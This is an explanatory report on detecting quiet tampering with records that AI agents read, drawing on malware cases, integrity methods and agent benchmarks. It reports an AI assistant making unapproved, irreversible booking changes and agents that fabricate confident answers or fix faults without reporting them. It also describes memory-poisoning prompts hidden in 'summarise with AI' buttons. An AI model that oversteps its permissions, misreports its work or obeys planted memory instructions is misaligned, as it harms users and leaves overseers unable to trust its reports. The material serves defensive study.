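# Detecting quiet tampering with the records that AI systems use to make decisions

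## What is quiet tampering, and why do defences against data theft miss it?

Quiet tampering means changing, adding or removing records so that they still look valid and nothing visibly fails. For example, an attacker might replace a bank account number in a supplier file with another in the correct format, or delete a line from a log. The database still answers queries, and the people and programs that depend on it have no particular reason to stop using it. Quiet tampering is a kind of integrity attack, which makes data or computation wrong rather than stealing data or shutting a system down.

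The problem is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI agents make it worse. An agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, that can look things up, operate other software and take actions such as placing an order without a person approving each step. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may find it odd that the supplier has suddenly changed banks, but an agent often has little information beyond the record itself.

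Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent uses a table of 10,000 supplier records to decide whom to order from, what to pay and where to send the money. Each record holds a bank account, an approved price and a credit limit. An intruder has altered 50 of the records. Some now list a bank account that the intruder controls, and others list a price that is a few per cent too high. Every altered entry has the right format, and the other 9,950 records are correct.

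### Two senses of integrity

*Data Integrity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), defines the three traditional aims of computer security. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information, availability means timely and reliable access to it, and integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Somebody who copies the supplier table violates confidentiality, and somebody who knocks the database offline violates availability. The intruder who made the 50 edits violated only integrity. Some integrity attacks are obvious. The guide includes ransomware, which scrambles data until the victim pays, so the victim finds out at once. Its quieter examples include an attacker who changes payroll information for personal gain.

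NIST's glossary lists more than twenty definitions of "integrity", some about unauthorised change and others about accuracy. In *The Age of Integrity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes a narrow sense, that nobody has tampered with the data in storage or in transit, from a broad sense, that the data is correct from collection, through every use and transformation, until deletion. Honest mistakes violate integrity in the broad sense, and Schneier argues that a system that cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach even if no one manipulated anything.

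Suppose a fraudster posts a convincing letter on a supplier's letterhead, and a clerk types the new account number into the table. Nobody has altered the record since the clerk saved it, so its integrity in the narrow sense is intact, but the next payment still goes to the fraudster. The IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* reproduces a definition from an industrial-security standard that covers whether data values stay constant but not whether their source deserves trust. Cryptography can protect integrity in this narrow sense very well, but the purchasing agent also needs the account number to come from a trustworthy source.

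A longer essay, Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, divides the broad sense by where failures occur: at input, in processing, in storage, or in the use of information outside its proper context. The last is closer to privacy and matters less here, but any of the other three can give an agent a wrong number.

### How records reach an agent's decision

An LLM bases its decisions on its context window, the text it has before it at that moment. Software around the model fills the window. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that inserting data from tools and memory into the window gives attackers far more to target. A record store is any place that an agent reads from or writes to, and the route into the window differs from store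 to store.

The agent queries a database and gets matching rows back as text. For documents such as contracts or purchasing policies, search software finds passages that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Agent memory consists of text or facts that the agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Anthropic, for example, offers a memory tool that lets its model Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist across conversations. The purchasing agent may check a log of past events to see whether it has already paid an invoice, and human investigators will want the same log if something goes wrong. The agent may also read tool outputs, such as a live price feed, once and never save them.

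A record can be falsified long before it causes harm. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory entry into six phases (write, store, retrieve, execute, share, and forget or roll back) and notes that an entry poisoned in the write phase may do damage only at execution. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such memory poisoning, illustrates it with the routine task of taking on a new vendor. Similarly, an altered account number in the supplier table does no harm until an invoice arrives.

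Much writing on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a document and the model obeys it. An attacker who gets a wrong value into the model's context window doesn't need a hidden command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls a related danger "judgment manipulation". The agent has to read data to make a decision, so the data can sway the decision even if the agent never mistakes it for a command. The paper proposes a requirement for changes that are irrelevant to the task, such as flattering wording in a manuscript under review. That requirement doesn't cover an altered price, because a purchasing agent should take price into account.

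### How a record goes wrong

MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, includes this kind of tampering under *Data Manipulation* (2020), which covers adversaries who insert, delete or manipulate data to influence outcomes or hide their activity. The category has three branches, for data in storage, data moving between systems, and data being displayed. One hacking group, APT38, appears in all three. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it created, deleted and altered records in databases behind transactions on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. It also manipulated SWIFT messages on their way to a printer and removed traces of fraudulent transactions from PDF files as users opened them, so a bank employee who compared the screen with the printout might have been comparing two falsified copies.

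That scheme leaves gaps for the present purpose, since it sorts by location and assumes a correct original. Research on outsourced databases fills some of them. Zhang, Dong and Wang (2018), in *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases*, ask what a customer must verify when another company stores the data and answers the queries. They name four properties:

- Authenticity: the results come from the real dataset, without tampering.
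- Soundness: every record in the answer satisfies the query.
- Completeness: the answer contains every record that satisfies it.
- Freshness: the answer reflects the latest version of the data.

It is easy to overlook whether records are complete and up to date. If the agent asks for all approved suppliers of copper pipe and the answer omits the cheapest, the order goes to the wrong firm even though every record the agent received is genuine. An intruder can also restore last year's version of a record. The account number in it was once correct, and any seal on it may still be valid.

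Together, the two schemes give five ways a supplier record can mislead the agent. Someone may edit the record in storage. Something may alter it as the agent reads it, either in transit or at the last step. It may be false from the start, like the entry from the forged letter. It may be missing, because someone deleted it or never wrote it. Or the agent may get an old version instead of the current one.

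### Who did it

The obvious suspects are outsiders, such as the group FIN13. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it injected fraudulent transactions that looked legitimate into companies' networks and stole money in small amounts.

Insiders are harder to deal with because they are authorised writers, meaning people, programs or agents with permission to change a record, whether or not the change is true. Access controls don't block an authorised writer who enters a false value through the normal screen, or an intruder who has hijacked an authorised program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the supplier table. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The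 audit logs correctly record that the agent's account took each action, but they don't show that an attacker was behind it. The logs therefore look legitimate, and the tampering is detected late.

Some wrong values in a company's tables will come from its own AI agents, with no attacker involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was trying to get its user into gym classes. It made unapproved changes in the booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Agents' ordinary mistakes may do more damage overall. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undid the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect editor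 would end up with the original document. After 20 steps, three of the strongest models of spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, mostly through infrequent but severe errors. The researchers also gave four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code, and those models did slightly worse with the tools than without them. The 25% figure should not be applied to an agent that updates one field at a time, because the test involved repeated, heavy rewriting and models did better on databases than on ordinary prose.

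The last cause is accident. Schneier on Security lists among integrity failures the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, which happened because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. Accidents matter to anyone looking for tampering because a typing error and a malicious edit can look identical in the table.

### Why theft monitors see nothing

Defences against data theft look for exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Theft requires external communication, so an agent with no outbound channel is fairly safe from it. For the same reason, monitoring software inspects outgoing emails, uploads and web requests for sensitive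 material.

Tampering with the supplier table needs no outbound channel of that kind. The attacker sends in fifty account numbers, about a thousand characters of text, and needs no data back. The agent then reads the table and pays invoices through the company's own bank, as it does every day, so the money leaves by an approved route. More sophisticated tools also miss this if they only check outgoing data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* recommends marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any action that would send it to an unauthorised destination. That is a sensible defence against theft, but it doesn't stop the tampering, because the payment system is an authorised destination for account numbers.

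Encryption, the other main way to keep data confidential, helps somewhat. MITRE ATT&CK recommends it because an attacker who cannot read the data will struggle to make a tailored change. But the agent has to read the data, so anyone who takes over its account can read it too. Encryption also doesn't correct a value that was already wrong when it was encrypted.

Theft defences can still help against tampering. MITRE ATT&CK also observes that an attacker would typically need a long campaign of information gathering to manipulate a complex system to the desired effect, and a monitor might catch that stage if the attacker copies files out. Some attacks also combine tampering with theft. In a scenario from Microsoft, hidden instructions in a shared document eventually lead an assistant to rewrite its own memory, after which the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. A theft monitor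 has a chance of detecting those updates. It has hardly any chance of catching an insider who already knows the table and wants only to redirect payments.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Detecting tampering therefore means examining the records themselves. One common tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A hash function turns a supplier record into a string of fixed length, and changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different string. Zhang and colleagues specify a function that is one-way, so nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the data, and collision-resistant, so nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

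An intruder who can rewrite both a record and the hash stored beside it can compute a new hash to match the altered record. A digital signature prevents this. The signer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Without the private key, the intruder cannot make a valid signature for the altered record. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend hashing to whole logs and tables. NIST's *Integrity authentication* describes the resulting assurance as one that data has not changed *since* someone created the signature. If the company signed the record after the clerk typed in the fraudster's account, the signature will still verify.

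Provenance, the recorded history of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards, covers that earlier period. It records who entered the account number, which letter or telephone call they relied on, and who approved it. This history can expose a weak source, but it is not enough to show that information from a respectable source was right.

### How often an alarm is right

A hash comparison shows whether a record has changed. Many other methods give only grounds for suspicion, and judging them requires three measures. Sensitivity is the share of altered records that a test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound records that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged records that are altered, which is the measure that matters to the person reviewing them.

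Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. Of the 50 altered supplier records it flags 45. Of the 9,950 sound ones it flags 5%, or about 498. The positive predictive value is then

45 / (45 + 498) ≈ 0.08,

so about 8% of the alarms are right and eleven out of twelve are false. The trouble is the base rate, meaning how common altered records are to begin with. Here it is one in 200, and a small percentage of a very large sound group outnumbers a large percentage of a tiny altered one.

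Improving the sensitivity barely helps. Even if the test caught all 50, only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises that share to about 31%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to about 82%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for systems that scan computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them due to intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

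An 8% hit rate may still be useful. One person could phone 543 suppliers to confirm their details in a few weeks, and would reach 45 of the 50 bad records. Phoning all 10,000 suppliers would take far longer. But the same list would be useless for freezing payments automatically, because 498 honest suppliers would go unpaid.

The test to try depends on how the record went wrong. The table uses four more terms. Reconciliation compares two separately kept records of the same facts. An invariant is a relation that correct records must satisfy, such as parts adding up to a total. Content screening checks whether an entry is harmful by looking only at its text. An external anchor is a copy of a log's latest hash, kept where the log's operator cannot alter it.

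| How the record went wrong | Example in the supplier table | Methods that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited in storage | A new account number overwrites the old one | Hashes or signatures from before the edit; reconciliation |
| Altered as the agent reads it | The table is right, but the agent receives another price | Signature check at the agent's end; comparison of the agent's input with the store |
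| False when entered, or changed by an authorised writer | A clerk types in an account from a forged letter | Provenance; reconciliation with outside records; invariants; statistical tests; content screening where the entry is text |
| Deleted | The cheapest supplier disappears | Hash-based logs and completeness checks; reconciliation |
| Never written | Nobody enters an agreed price cut | Reconciliation with the supplier's own records |
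| Rolled back | Last year's account returns, with a valid old signature | Freshness check against an external anchor |

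## How were known cases of data sabotage carried out, and how were they discovered?

Three of the best-documented cases of data sabotage are older than today's AI agents: two operations against nuclear engineers in the 2000s and the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. In a fourth case, from 2026, companies tried to plant entries in the memories of AI assistants.

### fast16

fast16 is a piece of malicious software, with components dating from 2005, that made engineering programs give wrong answers. It became public only in April 2026, through SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). Its main component was a driver, a low-level program that sat between Windows and the disk. When someone opened an engineering program, the driver compared the program's code with 101 patterns as the computer read it into memory, and replaced the parts that matched. Most of the replacements redirected the program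 from one instruction to another. One added a block of arithmetic that rescaled numbers in three of the program's internal arrays, so the calculation ran as usual but produced a wrong result.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, confirmed that fast16 targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials, and explosions. It tampered only with simulated explosions, and only once the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, so anyone who tested the software on a car crash would have got the right answer. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion bomb.

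Symantec found three versions of the tampering. In one of them, the malware lowered the program's figures for stress inside the material, which represent its pressure. The reduction followed a straight line, from 100% of the true value at a density of 30 to 1% at a density of 60. At density *d* the program therefore reported this fraction of the true stress:

1 − 0.99 × (*d* − 30) / 30

That comes to about 97% at a density of 31 and 90% at 33, so an engineer would have seen no sudden jump. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the code, describes a similar pattern, in which the code left low values unchanged, reduced middle values linearly, and replaced high values with a constant.

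In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the physicist David Albright says that engineers would probably not have found it unusual for values to be 1 to 5% too low. By the formula above, a simulation stays within that range only up to a density of about 31.5, so a specialist might well have found results beyond that point odd. Symantec also thinks an expert could have spotted inconsistencies, because changing one quantity can make it conflict with others that depend on it.

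A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread the fast16 driver to other computers on the same network. The aim was that an engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer.

It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded from the false figures. Zero Day, drawing on interviews with Symantec's researchers, reports that fast16 made successful designs look like failures, and Albright is confident that the target was Iran's weapons programme. Symantec's report leaves the question open. In its test, the tampered program showed the material compressing more than it really would, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the false results were simply discouraging. On either account, the engineers would have lost time.

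Nobody has established how long the sabotage lasted. The code contains separate adjustments for up to ten builds of the two programs, which Symantec takes as a sign that the attackers followed their victims' software updates over several years.

The discovery came from a search through collections of old malware, not from a suspicious calculation. SentinelOne's researchers were looking for early uses of Lua, a small scripting language that several advanced hacking groups have built into their tools. They found a Lua-based program from 2005 that contained a leftover file path with the name "fast16". The same name appears in a list of drivers, leaked in 2017, that the US National Security Agency's hackers used to recognise other groups' malware on a machine. Its entry reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". In Zero Day's slightly different account, the leak came first, and a SentinelOne researcher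 found the sample in 2019 but couldn't decipher it until years later, when he and a colleague used AI. By then the file had long been available on VirusTotal, a public site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus engines. When SentinelOne published its report, only one engine flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

The victims may have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what. Symantec observed that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after adding support for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the new version for strange results and went back to the old one, so the attackers began targeting that version too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as a second team that had never upgraded.

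SentinelOne says that verifying the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the operation. That system would have had to be outside the facility's network. The worm spread only to machines with local addresses, and it did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products unless its operators forced it to. A computer on the same network running one of those products might therefore also have given the correct answer, but nobody could have known to trust it over the infected machines.

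Hashing the program's file would have been of limited use against fast16, which changed the code as it was loaded into memory and left the file on the disk alone. Even a clean computer reading the same disk would have computed the vendor's original hash. Symantec recommends regularly listing the drivers on every machine and looking more closely at any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. That check might have found fast16 without anyone having to understand the physics.

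### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel created Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. According to Zero Day, it increased the pressure inside the centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while sending the operators false data showing the machines working normally. Engineers usually call this a replay, because the malware played earlier, normal readings back to the control room. If Zero Day's account of fast16 is right, that program deceived people in the opposite way, by making good designs look bad.

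The false readings looked normal because they matched those of a healthy plant. The attackers also kept the physical damage gradual so that the engineers could not identify the cause. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in autumn 2007 and that it stayed undetected for three years. It eventually spread to computers outside Natanz and crashed them. Investigators found the malware by examining those crashes, not by noticing the false readings.

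A pressure gauge with its own display, independent of the infected control system, would have given the operators a second reading to compare with the system's. They also had the broken centrifuges, which were evidence that no malware could falsify. But centrifuges also break for ordinary reasons, so the number of failures would have looked suspicious only if the engineers had a good idea of the usual rate.

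Zero Day adds that Stuxnet kept doing harm after it was discovered, because Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. People who learn that some of their readings were false may stop trusting the accurate ones too.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to send forged payment orders for nearly $1 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept a dollar account. The New York Fed paid out $101 million, of which $20 million came back from Sri Lanka and $81 million went to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared. The thieves also quietly altered the central bank's own records in Dhaka so that its staff would not see the orders in time to cancel them.

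BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) analyses malware that the company believes the thieves used. The malware first overwrote two bytes of the bank's SWIFT software while that software was running. Those bytes held an instruction to jump to an error routine if a certain check failed. Without the instruction, a failed check counted as a pass, and the malware could run commands on the bank's message database. It then deleted the records of particular transfers and changed the amounts in messages that reported account balances.

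The SWIFT software also printed a confirmation of each transfer, so the malware intercepted the confirmations and sent doctored copies to the printer. According to a criminal complaint that the US Department of Justice filed in 2018, the hackers interfered with both the confirmations and the database, and used further malware to delete the evidence of their concealment. The complaint also links the theft to intrusions at four other banks.

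The thieves had stolen an operator's login and sent the orders from the bank's own system, so SWIFT processed them as orders from an authorised user. They therefore looked normal in New York. Fortune (2016) quotes a New York Fed statement that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders.

The concealment lasted about forty hours, but the thieves had started much earlier. The Department of Justice reports that at least three of the bank's computers tried to download a file from a fake job application in early 2015, a year before the theft. Das and Spicer's July 2016 Reuters investigation describes test runs between 24 January and 2 February, when the hackers logged in briefly several times and once deleted files from a database.

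Das and Spicer also report that on the morning of Friday 5 February, the first day of the weekend in Bangladesh, an official went to collect the overnight confirmations and found that nothing had printed. The printer had broken down before, so he assumed an ordinary fault and asked colleagues to fix it, which they put off until the next day. This differs from BAE Systems' description of doctored printouts. BAE Systems worked out from the code what the malware could do, whereas the Reuters account follows a police report on what the staff saw, so the doctored printing may have failed. If it had worked, the staff would have had no reason to worry about the printer.

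On Saturday the SWIFT software would not start. The Star's *Software, printer problems delayed discovery of Bangladesh heist* (2016) reports an error message that NROFF.EXE "is missing or changed". According to BAE Systems, nroff.exe is the legitimate SWIFT program through which the malware sent its doctored confirmations to the printer. The message therefore seems to have come from a working integrity check, but the staff had no reason to read it that way. Around 12:30 that afternoon, they printed the messages by other means and found queries from New York about payments they had never ordered. The Star, which carried an early Reuters report based on the police filing, dates this step to 8 February. Das and Spicer's date of Saturday fits better with the emails the bank sent to New York that day, one of which said its system had been hacked.

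Staff in New York had sent those queries partly by luck. They had already questioned 12 of the orders because the money was going to individuals. But Das and Spicer found that the word "Jupiter" caused the most alarm. It was part of the address of a bank in the Philippines and also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions.

A simple comparison with past payments could have stopped the money much sooner. Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, about 36 a month, and none were to individuals. On 4 February, 35 orders arrived in about four hours. The Fed rejected them for formatting errors, and the thieves corrected and resent them all. The four payments that ended up in the Philippines all went to accounts in individuals' names. A rule that held every payment to an individual for a phone call would have caught all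 $81 million and raised no false alarms on that account in the preceding eight months. These figures come from a source close to Bangladesh Bank, which was preparing a compensation claim against the Fed. The Fed declined to comment on them, but both sides could check the message counts. According to former employees, the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns a day after the payments.

The other missing check was reconciliation through a channel the thieves did not control. The New York Fed sent its questions over SWIFT to the same system the thieves had sabotaged. When staff in Dhaka discovered the theft, they emailed an address that the Fed monitored only on weekdays. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour telephone line for its account holders.

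### Recommendations planted in AI assistants

Microsoft (2026) found a milder form of tampering that targets agent memory. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. It links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the prompt combined the summary request with other instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services.

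If an assistant complies, it saves an entry that looks like any preference the user has expressed. For example, if an employee who shares a memory with the purchasing agent clicks such a button on a supplier's blog, the agent could recommend that supplier weeks later. The supplier table would show nothing unusual because nobody had changed it. The 31 companies behind the prompts were legitimate businesses, including one that sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding the buttons to a website are freely available.

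The figure of 50 counts attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how long any entry lasted. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its own assistant, Copilot, no longer behaved as people had previously reported. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies will try to tamper with an assistant's memory when it is easy to do, but it does not estimate how many memories they have changed.

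The researchers found the prompts while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. Microsoft suggests that companies search their own traffic for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "authoritative" in the prompt. This search is easy to run and would have caught the published examples, but it could miss a prompt that said "keep in mind" or was written in another language. Users can also hover over a link to see the full prompt before they click, or read through the assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Reading the memories works however an entry got there, as long as the user remembers what they told the assistant months ago.

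### The cases that nobody found

Luck played a large part in these discoveries. Stuxnet spread too far, the printer in Dhaka stopped working, and a bank's address happened to contain the name of a sanctioned ship. Researchers found fast16 because they were interested in the history of a scripting language. In the four cases, only the New York Fed's staff are known to have looked at the false records and doubted them, and by then five payments had gone through.

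The known cases are a poor guide to the rest because an operation that no accident exposed would not be on the list. Suppose attackers carry out 10 clumsy operations and 90 careful ones, and investigators discover 80% of the clumsy ones but only 2% of the careful ones. The investigators will know of eight clumsy operations and about two careful ones. To them, most saboteurs will seem to make mistakes, although nine in ten do not. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in the chance of discovery has a similar effect. Investigators therefore cannot learn from the known cases how common quiet tampering is, how long it usually lasts, or what share of it people detect.

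The known cases probably mislead in two ways. The three older operations all used malware, which investigators could find and analyse years later. An insider who edits 50 supplier records through the normal screen leaves no such program behind, so edits of this kind are likely to be under-represented. Thefts are also more likely to surface than other sabotage, because someone eventually notices the missing money. Bangladesh Bank would have found $101 million gone from its account whether or not the printer worked. Engineers may never notice that a simulation is wrong, and a company may never notice that its agent slightly favours one supplier.

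The cases are much better evidence of what is possible, since a single example is enough to show that something can happen. fast16 shows that sabotage of calculations can escape public notice for two decades, even with a copy of the malware on a public website for much of that time. The three older cases also show that capable attackers plan for the victim to check the results. The makers of fast16 tried to infect nearby computers, the makers of Stuxnet falsified the control room's readings, and the thieves in Dhaka targeted both the database and the printer. A cross-check is therefore worth little if the attacker can reach both copies. Someone who wants to confirm a supplier's new account number should call a phone number from an old contract, because an intruder who can change the account number in a table may also be able to change the contact details.

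## Do AI agents notice when the data they read is wrong?

Agents rarely report a problem when a false value looks normal, although they sometimes reach the right answer anyway. Researchers can test this by running the same agent on the original data and on a deliberately altered copy, then comparing its answers.

### The ToxicBench experiments

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse data. The agent gets a small table and a question, such as which store had the highest revenue, and queries the table through a tool. In the clean run, the tool returns the true result, Store B with $450,000. In the altered run, a proxy program between the tool and the agent runs the same query but changes the name, so the agent reads Store A with $450,000. The tool still reports success, but the table stays correct, so an agent can find the right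 answer by checking the original rows.

Some of the alterations change a number. For example, the proxy multiplies a total by a fixed factor, divides by the wrong denominator, leaves out a filter or converts units wrongly. Other alterations keep the number but change what it refers to, by swapping two labels, exchanging a trial's treatment and control groups, or supplying an outdated description of a column. Checking that a figure is plausible won't catch a swapped label, because $450,000 is a plausible revenue even under the wrong label.

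Tao and Yin record what the agent did after it received the altered value, using three main measures:

- Blind compliance: the agent gave the altered answer without checking it or mentioning a problem.
- Adoption after checking: the agent made a fresh, relevant query but still gave the altered answer.
- Recovery: the agent checked the value or pointed out a problem, and then gave the right answer.

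A query counts as a check even if the proxy alters its result too.

In the main experiment, a GPT model answered 118 questions in each of three frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools). Altering the data lowered its success rate from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents, and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These drops understate the harm of reading a false value, because the agent never received one in 14 to 26% of the altered runs. Among the runs where it did, 38% in LangGraph, 53% in smolagents and 27% in AutoGen ended in blind compliance.

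Tao and Yin also compared three models on 58 of the tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three frameworks.

| Model | Calculations, clean data | Calculations, altered data | Labels and sources, clean data | Labels and sources, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

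Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but the agent framework also affected the results. GPT-5.4-mini got 32% of the altered calculations right in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents, so a company can't assume that a model's measured resistance to tampering applies to its own agent.

Two people also read 200 runs from a later set of tasks, many of which gave the agent a second attempt. In 77 of these runs, the agent had received altered data. It made a genuine check in 64 of them and recovered in 60, but it reported a problem in only one final answer. A company relying on its agents to report problems would therefore often get correct answers without learning that there was a fault to fix.

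### Does a second look help?

Tao and Yin tested several ways of giving another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a second try at the 118 tasks. With one attempt, it got 89% of the altered tasks right. When it started again without seeing its first answers, its second answers were right on 100% of them. When it saw its first answers and was told to verify them, it got 90% right, and adding a checklist of things to look for, such as wrong units and mismatched labels, raised this to 97%.

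The automatic grader may partly explain why an instruction to verify did worse than starting again. On a separate set of 20 tasks, it marked 80% of the verified answers correct, while the human readers marked all of them correct. The safer conclusion is that explicit checking had no clear advantage over a plain second attempt, and either one roughly doubled the time taken.

The second attempt did so well because the proxy altered only the first suitable reading, so a later query could return the correct data. On ten tasks where the proxy could alter later readings too, human readers marked 80% of the plain second attempts correct, and 70% of those with the checklist. Across 1,572 runs of this kind, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent checked and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check also returned altered data, so the agent had no good evidence to act on.

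In a smaller experiment that isolated the effect, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about three public datasets, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The prompt warned it that tool outputs might be inaccurate. For the altered data, the proxy made the requested figure 25% too high or too low everywhere it appeared in the result. The model got all 24 questions right with clean data and none right with altered data. It then either reviewed its earlier work or started afresh. With a clean second reading, it was right in 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 fresh starts. With another altered reading, it was right in none of the reviews or fresh starts.

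The model could have done better, because the proxy altered only the requested figure and left the raw rows and other calculations correct. The model could have checked an average, for instance, by dividing the sum by the count. It did not successfully make such a query in any of the 96 runs that received a second altered figure. Separate software can test these relations without relying on the agent to think of it.

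The purchasing agent has a similar problem if an intruder has edited the supplier table itself, because every lookup returns the same false account number. To detect this, it needs a different source, such as a bank statement showing where the last payment went. ToxicBench doesn't test whether agents would look for one, because every check in its main tasks uses the same files as the original query.

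### Old, contradictory and missing data

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) used a similar design with a wider range of faults. Their software records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, 40 of which involved bad data with no error message: an outdated value, two sources that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, or an empty result. An agent passed if it noticed the defect and said so, for instance by warning that a figure might be out of date.

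The best agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 29 of the 40, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 13. Two versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent each passed 19, and a GPT-4.1 mini agent passed 15. The same agents did much better on visible failures such as timeouts and refused permissions, where all but the Llama agent passed at least 39 of 40.

In one scenario, a user asked for India's most recent population figure, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current, and the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. An agent that ignores a visible date is unlikely to notice when someone replaces a supplier record with last year's version, especially if the record has no date.

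The agents did well when a tool's response contained a fabricated fact, passing 49 of 50 such scenarios. This seems to conflict with ToxicBench, where false values often went undetected. One possible reason is that a model can check a claim about the world against what it learned in training, but can't check a particular supplier's account number that way. Mazumder and Lia didn't test that explanation.

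They also added standard fixes to the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. On outdated data, the agent scored 4 out of 10 without any fixes and 3 with all of them. Retrying helps when a tool has failed temporarily, but it doesn't update an outdated record.

With only ten scenarios per fault, a difference of one or two passes means little. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and say readers should treat the findings as a hypothesis. The scenarios also contain clues, such as a year or a second value that disagrees with the first. A careful attacker would try to leave none, so agents may do worse against deliberate tampering than the pass rates suggest.

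### False answers without an attacker

An agent can also fabricate an answer when its data is incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended in a confident fabrication ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B.

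"Fabrication" here includes plausible arithmetic on incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned only half of a table's rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue across all rows. The true total was $48,750. Agents fabricated in 38% of runs with partial results like this, compared with 15% of runs in which the system denied access to a file. The researchers then kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs with a misleading partial result, 20% with an empty one, and 16% with an explicit refusal.

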